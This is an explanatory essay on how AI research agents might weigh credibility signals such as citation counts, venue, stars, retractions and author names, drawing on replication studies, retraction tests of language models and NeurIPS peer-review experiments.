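# How AI research assistants should judge the credibility of papers and code

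## What an agent sees when it finds a paper or a repository

A research agent is a language model that uses tools to search for, read and work with scientific papers or code, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Researchers and engineers use such agents to review literature, choose methods and find software. These tasks require judging credibility, which is how far a reader is justified in believing a claim or relying on code. Human readers have long relied on shortcuts for this, such as the name of the journal or the number of citations. An agent gets those shortcuts in machine-readable form for hundreds of sources at a time, and it often has little else to go on when it chooses what to read.

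In an invented example, a hospital's data team asks an agent for a way to fill in missing blood-test values in patient records. The agent finds a 2019 paper with 2,400 citations from a well-known journal, and a three-week-old preprint (a paper that its authors posted without waiting for peer review) with no citations. It also finds two code repositories. One has 9,000 stars, which are bookmarks that any user of the code-hosting site GitHub can add with a click, but nobody has changed its code for two years. The other has 35 stars, belongs to the preprint's authors and changed last Tuesday.

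At this point the agent has only a record of each paper, not the paper itself. Many agents query Semantic Scholar, a public index. The *Paper* page in the manual for semanticscholar, a Python library that fetches the index's records, lists these fields: abstract, authors, venue, publication date, citation count, a separate count of "influential" citations, and a link to a free PDF if there is one. For code, the record is mostly counts and dates. The *PaperQA2* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of research software, is a fair example. It lists 61 watchers, 770 forks (copies made by other users), 127 open issues, 158 releases and the time since the last change, none of which comes from running the code. It also notes which standard files exist, such as a readme and a licence.

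PaperQA2, a research agent from the research organisation FutureHouse, writes a keyword query, splits the papers it finds into passages, ranks the passages against the question, has a model write a scored summary of each one, and answers from the best summaries. According to Edison Scientific's *PaperQA2* documentation, it also fetches citation counts and journal-quality data from several providers and checks for retractions. Rodriques and Skarlinski (2025), in *PaperQA2 achieves SOTA performance on RAG-QA Arena's science benchmark*, add that the prompt for each summary includes the citation count and an estimate of journal quality, so the model that judges a passage's relevance also has information about the paper's popularity. The same announcement cites the tool's 7,000 GitHub stars as a sign of adoption. A paper-finding agent in *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for scientific agents,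 uses popularity more directly and can rank results by how recent or how highly cited they are.

To learn more, the agent needs the full text, which it may not be able to get. The reading agent in *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (2026) tries a local folder, then Semantic Scholar's links, then the paper's permanent identifier. If all three fail, it works from the title and abstract. *Distribird* (2026), a tool that mines papers for statistical assumptions, avoids this problem by searching only open-access papers, so it never considers the rest. It also looks up every paper its web-searching model proposes, in case the model made up the reference.

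Agents often don't look inside a paper even when its text is one step away. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) logged an agent's moves on 540 questions, each with one correct paper to find. With short keyword queries, the right paper appeared in the search results on 476 questions. On 277 of those, the agent never looked inside it and then failed the question. Even when the paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent left it unopened in 83 of 175 cases. Li and Zhao then forced the agent to look inside an unread paper after each search. It ran 27.4% more searches within papers, but it reached the right paper on only 199 questions instead of 191, and accuracy stayed at 24.6%. Most of the extra reading evidently went to the wrong papers, so it matters how the agent chooses what to open, and it makes that choice from the record. The exact rates may not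 carry over to the open web, because Li and Zhao had stocked their index with the full text of the target papers.

### Four questions inside one word

If the hospital's agent asks which of its four finds is "credible", it could mean several things. Does the method fill gaps as accurately as its authors claim? Does the code do what its authors say? Is the code safe to run, given that installing a package can execute a stranger's code with the agent's permissions? Is any of this relevant to this hospital's blood tests?

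These questions can easily have different answers. A sound paper can come with code that leaves out a step, and code that follows its paper faithfully can implement a method that never worked. A malicious copy of a good repository might compute everything correctly while also sending the hospital's passwords elsewhere. Researchers now study mismatches between papers and code. *SciCoQA* (2026) is a benchmark in which a model receives a paper with its code and has to list the points where they disagree. *Dude* (2026) tested several detection methods on 20 real pairs of paper and code. Another model checked the reported mismatches, and the authors settled doubtful cases by hand.

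Popularity is least useful for judging relevance. *Idea2Prior* (2026), which describes a system for finding earlier work related to a research idea, notes that a citation link does not by itself establish that two papers are conceptually related. If most of the 2,400 citations come from people restoring damaged photographs, they are weak evidence that the paper is relevant to blood tests. The count may also be incomplete, because an index can list a preprint and its published version as separate records, which a reader has to match up.

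Truth needs to be divided further, because a finding can be rechecked in several ways and people use the names for these checks loosely. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) acknowledges that the organisation's own "reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most researchers would call replication. The Center now separates three checks under the umbrella term "repeatability".

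- **Reproducibility** means that the same analysis of the same data gives the reported result. The agent runs the 2019 authors' script on the 2019 authors' patient records and gets their error rate.
- **Robustness** means that other reasonable analyses of the same data give a consistent result. The agent keeps the records but leaves out patients with a single visit, a choice that the authors could just as well have made, and the method still beats its rivals.
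- **Replicability** means that new data bearing on the same question give a consistent result. Another team tries the method on records from a different hospital.

A paper that passes one check may still fail the next. If a bug in the script inflates the method's results, everyone who reruns the script will get inflated results too. Research agents are prone to treating a successful rerun as confirmation of the finding, because rerunning code is the easiest check for them to do and because computer science has tended to define reproducibility as re-computation, a definition that *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* rejects as too narrow.

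*A framework for assessing the trustworthiness of scientific research findings* (Nosek, Allison and colleagues, PNAS, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of what a credibility signal should indicate. In this framework, trustworthiness depends on how people produced and checked a finding, so a trustworthy finding can still turn out wrong. The criteria include whether the researchers are accountable for their conduct (for instance, by disclosing who paid them), whether others can evaluate the work, and whether anyone has. The others are whether the study takes existing knowledge into account, controls bias and keeps random error down, and whether its claims stay within the evidence. The framework does not count institutional prestige or the researcher's fame.

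Nosek and colleagues argue that, in practice, readers rely on proxies for credibility. The main one is publication in a peer-reviewed journal, with extra credit for the journal's impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations its papers receive. Nosek and colleagues see little support for the idea that papers in high-impact journals are more trustworthy. *A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility* cites earlier findings that researchers default to the impact factor when they judge work outside their own field. An agent that goes from blood tests to protein folding in an afternoon is often in that position. Nosek and colleagues still don't recommend abandoning indicators, because people will decide whom to believe regardless, and without good indicators they may go by who made the claim or whether it feels right.

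They also offer two distinctions that work just as well for code. The first is between doing something and doing it well. Someone who reads "We randomised the patients" or "this repository has tests" still doesn't know how good the randomisation or the tests are. The second is between authors vouching for their own work and someone independent having examined it.

### Who controls a signal, and what it costs to fake

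The second distinction extends to a classification of everything the hospital's agent can observe.

| Who controls the signal | Examples | What faking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The author | Abstract, reported results, readme, date of last change | A few minutes of typing |
| The crowd | Citations, stars, forks, downloads | Friends, money or many accounts |
| A third party | Acceptance by a journal, retraction notice, another team's replication | Fooling or paying the third party |
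| The agent itself | Reading the code, rerunning it, trying it on its own data | Guessing the test in advance |

The rows overlap. Authors cite themselves, so they control a small part of their own citation counts. A third party's approval is only as reliable as its standards, and Nosek and colleagues point to predatory journals, which publish with little or no quality control, and to paper mills, which sell places on the author list. Even the agent's own test is partly under the author's control if the agent runs the example that came with the code. Once the hospital's agent is satisfied that the code is safe to run, it can do a better test by hiding some blood-test values that it knows, having each program fill them in, and comparing the results with the real values. An author who has never seen the records would find this test hard to rig. The test also settles the question of relevance,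 though it proves nothing about other hospitals.

Authority cues are signals about who stands behind a source rather than about its content, and they can appear in any of the first three rows. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) borrows two terms for them from older research on how people judge sources. Presumed credibility is based on general assumptions about a kind of source, such as a government office or a newspaper, while reputed credibility is based on what third parties report. A university address mostly adds presumed credibility and a prize mostly adds reputed credibility, but a source can have either without anyone having checked the specific claim.

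How hard a signal is to fake matters more once someone can gain by faking it. The American social scientist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it measures. This is now known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana, where contractors earned money for gains in pupils' test scores and taught the children the answers to test items. Another was Chicago, where people suspected the vote count, despite its elaborate precautions, but trusted the census, which had hardly any. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs and money, while the census had decided very little until shortly before.

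A signal that is easy to fake can still be reliable if nobody has a reason to fake it. The date of a repository's last change was probably reliable when only curious programmers looked at it. But sellers already supply stars in bulk, and every agent that sorts by stars or citations increases the reward for having them.

### How far a signal should move a reader

A signal that somebody could fake may still carry information, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. It is easiest in odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is 3 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

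odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The odds before the signal come from the base rate, which is the share of comparable claims that hold up. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the signal appears with sound claims than with unsound ones.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 claims hold up, a base rate of 50%. (This is close to the result in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), where about half of the claims replicated.) A signal such as shared data appears with 40 of the 50 sound claims and 20 of the 50 unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 40%, or 2, which changes the odds from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Counting the claims gives the same answer, since 60 carry the signal and 40 of those hold up. Of the 40 claims without the signal, only 10 hold up, so its absence should lower a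 reader's estimate to 25%.

The same signal raises the probability much less when a claim is unlikely to begin with. With a base rate of 10%, a likelihood ratio of 2 raises it to only 18%. In these terms, Campbell's law means that once people who make unsound claims learn to show the signal as often as everyone else, the ratio falls to 1 and the signal no longer changes the probability.

The ratios for several signals can be multiplied only if the signals are independent. For venue and citations, that means that among sound claims, and also among unsound ones, knowing the venue doesn't help you predict the citations. If that held, and a good venue and a high citation count each had a ratio of 2, the product would be 4, which would raise a probability of 50% to 80%. But venue and citations are far from independent, because the venue itself affects how often a paper is cited. *The impact factor's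 Matthew effect* (2009) set out to isolate that influence by using papers that had each been published in two different journals. Both versions have the same text, so if citations differ strongly with the journal, the difference is due to the journal.

The hospital's agent should use the second signal's ratio among papers in the same venue. If sound papers in that journal are 1.2 times as likely as unsound ones to be highly cited, the odds rise from 2 to 1 to 2.4 to 1, which is a probability of 71%, well below 80%. The error grows quickly with more cues. If the agent treats venue, citations, university, famous co-author and stars as independent, with a ratio of 2 each, it gets odds of 32 to 1, or 97%, even though all five might result from the paper coming from one well-known laboratory.

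An agent that gives probabilities can be scored on calibration and resolution. It is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims it puts at 70% hold up. (Nosek and colleagues use "well-calibrated" differently, for claims that stay within their evidence.) Resolution is how well its forecasts separate claims that hold up from claims that don't. An agent that answers 50% every time in the invented example has perfect calibration but no resolution, so its forecasts are useless.

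The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim holds up and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. An agent that uses the one modest signal properly, forecasting 67% when it is present and 25% when it is absent, does slightly better, at about 0.21. An agent that treats the same signal as proof, forecasting 100% when it is present and 0% when it is absent, gets 30 of the 100 claims completely wrong and scores 0.30, which is worse than ignoring the signal and always forecasting 50%.

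## Citation counts, failed replications and retractions

The hospital's agent might well trust the 2019 paper more than the preprint because 2,400 later papers cite it. The likelihood ratio of a high citation count determines whether it should. Estimating that ratio requires a set of papers whose findings other teams have already tried to replicate. Three large social science projects produced such sets between 2015 and 2018, but researchers still disagree about what the sets show.

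### Do papers that fail to replicate get more citations?

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, combined the three projects. In psychology, 39% of the replications gave a significant result. In economics it was 61% of 18 studies, and among social science experiments in *Nature* and *Science* it was 62% of 21. From psychology, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy kept only the 41 papers on which experts had placed bets before the replications, which left 80 papers in all. A replication counted as a success if it found an effect in the original direction with a p-value of 0.05 or less. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.)

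By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations in Google Scholar than papers that replicated. The gap was about 16 citations a year after adjusting for features such as paper length and number of authors. Papers in *Science* at the time received about 38 citations a year, and papers in the three psychology journals received between 3 and 6. The gap was widest in *Nature* and *Science*, though it did not differ significantly between the three projects. In psychology alone, it was small and not significant.

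The gap also stayed about the same after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked later citations of 34 of the failed papers and found that only 12% acknowledged the failure. They suggest that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is interesting. The bets fit this explanation, because the papers that experts doubted also had more citations, so reviewers could have had the same doubts. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy could not test the explanation because they had no data on rejected papers. The pattern could also arise without lax reviewers, since surprising results are more likely both to be flukes and to attract attention.

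In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Raff found 139 papers in the shared files instead of 80 and could not work out which ones to drop, even with the original authors' help. The methods section of the 2021 paper suggests that the extra 59 are psychology papers without bets. All 100 psychology papers plus 18 from economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science* make 139, and keeping only the 41 psychology papers with bets makes 80.

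Raff's main statistical objection is to the Poisson model, a standard model for counts, which assumes that the variance equals the mean. The citation counts have a mean of 438 and a variance of 504,639. Under a Poisson distribution, their standard deviation would be about 21, and nearly every paper would have between 375 and 500 citations. The actual standard deviation is about 710, because a few papers have very high counts. Under the Poisson model, a gap of 153 citations would be overwhelming evidence, but randomly splitting 80 papers with a standard deviation of 710 into two equal groups could easily produce a gap of 160.

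This is a serious problem for a plain Poisson model, but Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which estimate the spread from the data instead of assuming it. They also gave each project its own baseline, which removes differences between heavily and lightly cited fields. The mismatch therefore doesn't overturn their result by itself, but with only 80 papers, a few very famous ones could still have a large influence.

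Raff then reran the comparison six ways, changing the model, the citation database and whether to include replications from medicine. The papers that failed to replicate did not have more citations in any of the six. Google Scholar counts showed no clear link between replication and citations. With Semantic Scholar counts, the papers that replicated had significantly more citations, even though the two databases' yearly counts correlated strongly. Raff attributes the inconsistent results to pooling fields with different citation habits. Pooling could create a spurious link in this data, because *Nature* and *Science* papers attract far more citations than psychology papers and also replicated more often. Separate baselines guard against this, which may be part of why the 2021 analysis had a different result.

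Raff's own solution is a hierarchical model that estimates the link between replication and citations separately for each field. It treats the fields as having something in common, so an estimate based on few papers moves towards the others. It also uses yearly citation counts for up to ten years and allows their variance to exceed their mean. Raff found no link in psychology, economics or social science, whichever database supplied the counts, but a positive link in medicine. Raff modelled machine learning separately and also found a positive link, both for papers that Raff had managed to reproduce and for papers with shared code. But Raff had chosen many of those papers out of personal interest, so they may not represent the field.

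Both sides of this dispute sort papers into successes and failures, which is a weakness. An original finding may be true even if a replication has a p-value above 0.05. The new study may have been too small to detect a modest effect, or may have differed from the original in some way that matters, and the next attempt might succeed. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* judged success by 13 methods, and the estimated success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the method. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also tried a measure without a cut-off, the size of the replicated effect relative to the original. A replicated effect as large as the original was associated with 85 fewer citations than no effect, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

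Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, tried to get around the small samples of earlier studies by predicting whether papers would replicate instead of repeating the experiments. They trained a machine-learning model on the text of 388 replication studies with known outcomes and applied it to more than 14,000 psychology articles, according to a summary in *The hidden complexity of the simple world of basic experimental psychology*. A paper's predicted chance of replicating was unrelated to its citations or the prestige of the author's university. It was higher for authors with more publications and citations over their careers, and lower for papers that had attracted media attention. Because the outcomes are predicted from text, the study could miss a link that isn't reflected in how a paper is written.

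In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) compared citations to 228 psychology papers before and after each failed to replicate. After the failure, the papers averaged 20.8 citations a year, 14% below the 24.1 their model predicted without it, and the gap grew with time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had found no significant change, but they had only 40 failed papers, and Clark and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100 to detect the effect reliably. Other criticism of the same papers could explain some of the decline. Even if the failed replications caused all of it, a popular paper that gets 14% fewer citations a year will still look popular to anyone who sorts by citation count.

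In the social sciences, the likelihood ratio of a high citation count is probably close to 1. Even if the gap of 153 is real, it is only about a fifth of the standard deviation, so a paper's count is very weak evidence of which group it belongs to. The SCORE programme, a much larger replication effort, also found only weak correlations between indicators of this kind and whether findings held up. The hospital's question belongs to medicine and machine learning, the two fields where Raff found a positive link, so its agent could reasonably raise its estimate for the 2019 paper a little, but it has no good basis for a large increase.

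### How 153 more citations became 153 times as many

Many agents would first encounter this research through UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*. Its subheading says non-replicable papers are "cited 153 times more", and the text later says "300 times more" for papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Both figures are differences in citation counts, not multiples. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's own wording is easy to misread, because they wrote that papers that replicate are "cited 153 times less", using "times" to mean occasions. Their regression table resolves the ambiguity by giving the yearly gap as 15.96 citations, which adds up to 153 in a little under ten years.

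An agent could have caught the error without the table. If the mean is about 438 citations and the two groups are the same size, a ratio of 153 would give the papers that replicated an average of about six citations each, which is absurd for a group that includes 13 papers from *Nature* and *Science*. With the same mean, the papers that did not replicate actually have about 1.4 times as many citations as those that did.

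Other outlets also made mistakes. *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations*, in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, repeated the multiple ("over 150 times more often"). It also described the 12% as the share of failed papers that acknowledge their own failure, when it is the share of later citations that mention the failure. Times Higher Education reported the 16 citations a year correctly but put the yearly gap for *Nature* and *Science* at 38 to 44. Those numbers are close to the two journals' impact factors, which Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had given only for comparison. The headline of Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* was correct.

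A press release from the researchers' own university that quotes both of them would be presumed about as credible as a secondary source can be, but this one still contained a misread number. An agent should not count the Swiss article as a second confirmation of the multiple, since its writers may have taken the figure from the press release. The agent should check any number that matters against the table in the paper.

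### Looking up a retraction

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper it has published. Unlike a citation count, it is a specific judgement by a third party, and an agent can look it up. The news site Retraction Watch keeps a database of retractions. Crossref, which registers the permanent identifiers (DOIs) of journal articles, distributes it. Each entry lists the paper's title, journal and DOI, and the nature of the problem. Tay writes in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that anyone can get the data free, as a file or through a programming interface.

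Not every paper in the database has been retracted. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, combined it with retractions flagged in the Scopus index and checked 219 of the most prominent papers by hand. They found that journals had retracted or withdrawn 153 of them. Another 26 had been replaced with new versions, 16 carried an "expression of concern", 12 had corrections or updates, and one had been reinstated after a retraction. The last 11 had no official notice, only criticism elsewhere. An agent that treats every match as a retraction would be wrong about many of these. It could also miss a real retraction, because some journals publish the retraction as a separate document with its own DOI, which a search for the original DOI may not find.

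A retraction for fraud or a serious mistake removes the paper's evidence for its finding. Plagiarism, duplicate publication and ethical violations don't necessarily make the finding wrong, although an agent may have other reasons not to use the paper. The absence of a retraction is much weaker evidence than its presence, partly because journals can be slow to retract. *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism.

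### What language models do with retracted papers

An agent that doesn't look up whether a paper has been retracted has to rely on what its language model learned in training. Thelwall and colleagues tested this in September 2024 with GPT-4o-mini and 217 prominent articles, most of them retracted and the rest subject to other concerns. They gave the model each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the research on the scale that the UK uses to assess its universities. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles got average scores between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". The team then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive, and only about 1% called the claim false. The model endorsed a claim about the earliest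 known cheetah that was based on a forged fossil, although the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

For two other articles, the researchers had accidentally pasted in the retraction notice in place of the abstract. Those two got average scores of 1.01 and 1.13, close to the bottom of the scale. The model could use a retraction when its input included the notice, which suggests that supplying the notice is a remedy.

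Rating quality is an indirect test, and a model might recall a retraction if asked about it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without web access whether 161 prominent papers had been retracted. All had been, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B identified 25 and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19. The models agreed far more often than expected by chance, so training had left some trace of the retractions, but their detailed explanations were usually wrong.

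Given titles and abstracts from a set of 34,070 sound articles, the three models wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.06% of their usable answers. At those rates, the answer "retracted" is strong evidence of a retraction, with a likelihood ratio in the hundreds, but "not retracted" lowers the odds of one by only about 15%. The models could not make up for this by reading the papers critically. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in the methods, they reported some in most of the published articles, and Gemma 3 did so in at least 97% of the articles from every journal.

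The low rate of false alarms may not hold for authors with a bad reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test by Konradin Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. The list contained 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the researcher with the most retractions on the site's list, 50 of Boldt's papers that still stand, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by the other J. Boldts. A flag on one of Boldt's papers therefore had a likelihood ratio below 3. The chatbots seem to have judged partly by the author's name, which is less reliable than checking a database that lists each paper separately.

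Chatbots do somewhat better when they can identify the paper. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, wrote 93 questions that each gave the conclusion of a retracted stem-cell paper and asked which study had reached it. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and noted the retraction in 46. Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers and noted the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-v3 used a retracted paper only once, but it made up references in 82 of its answers.

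AI tools built for literature searches may handle retracted papers worse than a general chatbot does. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. Each tool had to survey the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, report whether it had been retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 had the best result, getting all five tasks right for 8 of the 15 papers. The three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. SciSpace also included 8 of the 15 in its topic surveys without a warning, compared with 2 for Microsoft Copilot. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that some research tools rely on databases that aren't updated regularly. Requiring five correct answers is a strict standard, and 15 papers are too few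 to rank the tools with confidence.

Even reports about AI and retracted papers can conflict. Labenbacher and colleagues write that Gu and colleagues found ChatGPT using retracted cancer-imaging studies without a warning in over 70% of prompts. An MIT Technology Review article excerpted on beSpacific, describing what appears to be the same test, says that the chatbot was asked questions drawn from 21 papers, referred to retracted papers in five cases, and advised caution in three. An agent would need to read Gu's paper to find out which account is right.

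Tay's experiments show that a retraction recorded in a database can be missing from an AI tool's answer. Ai2 Scholar QA reported a famous retraction but missed an obscure one, probably because it had picked up the first from other papers that discussed it. Undermind missed a retraction when the title it received lacked the word "RETRACTED", though it caught one whose title included it. Scite's ordinary search labelled a paper as retracted, but its AI assistant could summarise the same paper without a warning. The "deep research" modes from OpenAI and Google, which search the open web, found the obscure retraction through a post on Retraction Watch. But when Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page and asked for a summary, neither ChatGPT nor Gemini mentioned the retraction.

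All these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a model cannot learn in training about a retraction that happens afterwards. Ordinary software can fix this by looking up the DOI of every paper the agent retrieves or receives as an upload, and putting any notice next to the text that the model reads. PaperQA2 already checks for retractions. Tay recommends leaving out retracted papers by default and labelling them clearly when a user has a reason to want them.

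### What a citation count is evidence of

A citation count is mostly evidence of attention. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* uses citations as a measure of scientific interest and reports that nearly 40% of psychology articles get five or fewer in their first three years, while only 1.3% get more than 50. A paper can be widely cited without being sound because of the reasons people have for citing. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work. It adds that Eugene Garfield, who founded the main citation index, thought citations reflected a source's usefulness, not its quality. Papers also keep collecting citations after they are retracted, and most of these citations are favourable.

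The citing papers are more informative than the citation count, which is the same whether or not any of them mention a failed replication. Some of their authors have tested the finding or know of someone who has. If 12% of the papers that cite a failed finding mention the failure, an agent that reads one at random will probably not find a mention. If it reads ten, it has a 72% chance of finding at least one, and if it reads twenty, the chance is 92%. It can do better by searching the citing papers for words such as "replicate" and "failed".

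Even famous work often has no replication. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* started from 89 highly cited clinical studies and found an eligible replication for only 24. When there is none, the agent has to look for partial checks. Of the 2,400 papers that cite the hospital's 2019 method, most probably mention it in a sentence of background. The useful ones are by researchers who ran the method on their own patient records and reported how large the errors were, especially if they had no connection to the original team and were comparing several methods, none of them their own. Five of those would be better evidence than the other 2,395 citations. The preprint's lack of citations is almost no evidence for or against it, because three weeks is hardly long enough for anyone to try the method and write up the result.

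## Venue, peer review and author names

The hospital's 2019 paper appeared in a well-known journal, so an editor and probably a few reviewers thought it worth publishing. Nobody has yet made that judgement about the preprint. An agent is likely to give this difference a lot of weight, because venue is the prestige cue that sways language models most. The weight it deserves depends on how well reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice tested part of this by having two committees judge the same papers.

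### Two committees, one paper

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs in 2014. They split the reviewers at random into two groups and had both judge about 10% of the submissions. The 2021 chairs repeated the test on a larger scale without telling the reviewers, and reported it in Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

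| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021 one committee accepted 206 papers and the other accepted 195, but only 99 papers were on both lists. Both committees rejected most of the submissions, so they disagreed on less than a quarter of all papers even though each rejected about half of what the other accepted. The 2014 figure for accepted papers is much less certain because it is based on only about 40 acceptances per committee.

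The 50% is an average over all accepted papers, and a paper that barely gets in has a worse chance with the second committee. In 2021 the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. If scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts the top 22.7%, a paper exactly at the first committee's cutoff has about a 35% chance with the second. The same assumptions predict that the second committee would accept 51% of the first one's papers, close to the actual 49%, so they seem reasonable. Papers just above and just below the cutoff both have about this 35% chance, so a reader should trust them about equally, even though only one has "NeurIPS" in its record.

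The conference also picks some accepted papers for talks, called orals and spotlights, but these labels appear to give an agent little evidence of quality beyond acceptance itself. The two committees made 54 such picks among the shared papers, and only three papers were picked by both. The other committee rejected 26 of the 54, or 48%, compared with 51% of papers accepted without a talk. None of the 26 was an oral, but there were only six orals.

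The 2021 chairs asked senior committee members about the disagreements. Respondents called the paper borderline in 48% of the answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in 7%. Sometimes one committee had found a wrong proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The chairs considered four papers fatally flawed, so the conference rejected them even though one committee had accepted them.

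Neither experiment gives the likelihood ratio of acceptance, because nobody knows which of the papers were sound. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that accepted papers for having long reference lists would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence used citations seven years later as a rough substitute for quality. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate significantly with citations. Among the 680 rejected papers that they could trace, there was a weak but real correlation of 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. But a correlation is harder to find among accepted papers, because their scores are all fairly high.

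Journals might do better, because their reviewers can ask for changes and check the revisions. But *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) cites a study by Rothwell and Martyn in which reviewers agreed about a manuscript no more than chance would predict.

### What the filter removes

Peer review still filters out many papers. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same 882 papers. Both rejected 462 of them, and authors withdrew another 118 after seeing the first reviews. A paper accepted by one committee was more than three times as likely as a rejected one to be accepted by the other. If an agent knows only that one paper was accepted and another was rejected, it should prefer the accepted one.

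*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists papers that describe some of their own results as hypothetical. Some were submitted to ICLR 2027, another large machine-learning conference, and others were posted on the preprint server arXiv. One submission labels its values "simulated placeholder results" and adds that real ones should replace them. Shah notes that such statements don't establish that anyone meant to mislead. Reviewers can still stop the ICLR papers, but the arXiv papers are already public, and an agent that reads only abstracts could easily miss these statements.

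For an unknown preprint, acceptance at a venue may be the only outside check a reader can find. If the preprint is new, a lack of acceptance means little. In 2021, NeurIPS took four months from the submission deadline to decisions, so a three-week-old preprint has hardly had time to be accepted anywhere. But the hospital's agent still can't assume that anyone outside the team has looked for mistakes, so it has to do more of the checking itself.

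The agent also needs to check the record of the particular conference, not just the publisher's name, because peer-reviewed conferences vary widely. *Opening Pandora's box* (Pirelli, 2026) compared social media offers to sell authorship with papers in conference proceedings from IEEE, a major engineering publisher. It found 2,062 papers with matching titles, in 366 proceedings. At the worst conference, they made up 23.5% of the papers.

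### The name on the title page

Reviewers can see who wrote a paper at some venues (single-blind review) but not at others (double-blind review). Tomkins and colleagues compared the two at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, by giving each paper to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who didn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 for one from a top university and 2.10 for one from a top company. A paper with a 25% chance of a positive review from a double-blind reviewer would have a 35% chance from a single-blind reviewer if it had a famous author, or 41% if it came from a top company.

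The assignment wasn't fully random, because reviewers first bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see author names tended to bid for papers from top institutions. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) also raises a problem with the statistical test, which uses noisy double-blind scores as a measure of a paper's quality. WSDM switched entirely to double-blind review the year after the experiment.

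Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided the bidding problem in *Nobel and novice* by using a single manuscript. Two of the team, who worked at the same institute, had written it: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. A finance journal's editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and reviewers then saw the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

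| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith (laureate) | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua (novice) | 65% | 10% |

Compared with showing reviewers no name, showing them the laureate's name roughly tripled the odds that they would not recommend rejection, and showing them the novice's name halved those odds. Readers most want reviewers to judge whether the data support the conclusions, and reviewers who saw the laureate's name were more likely to agree that they did, although the data and conclusions were the same.

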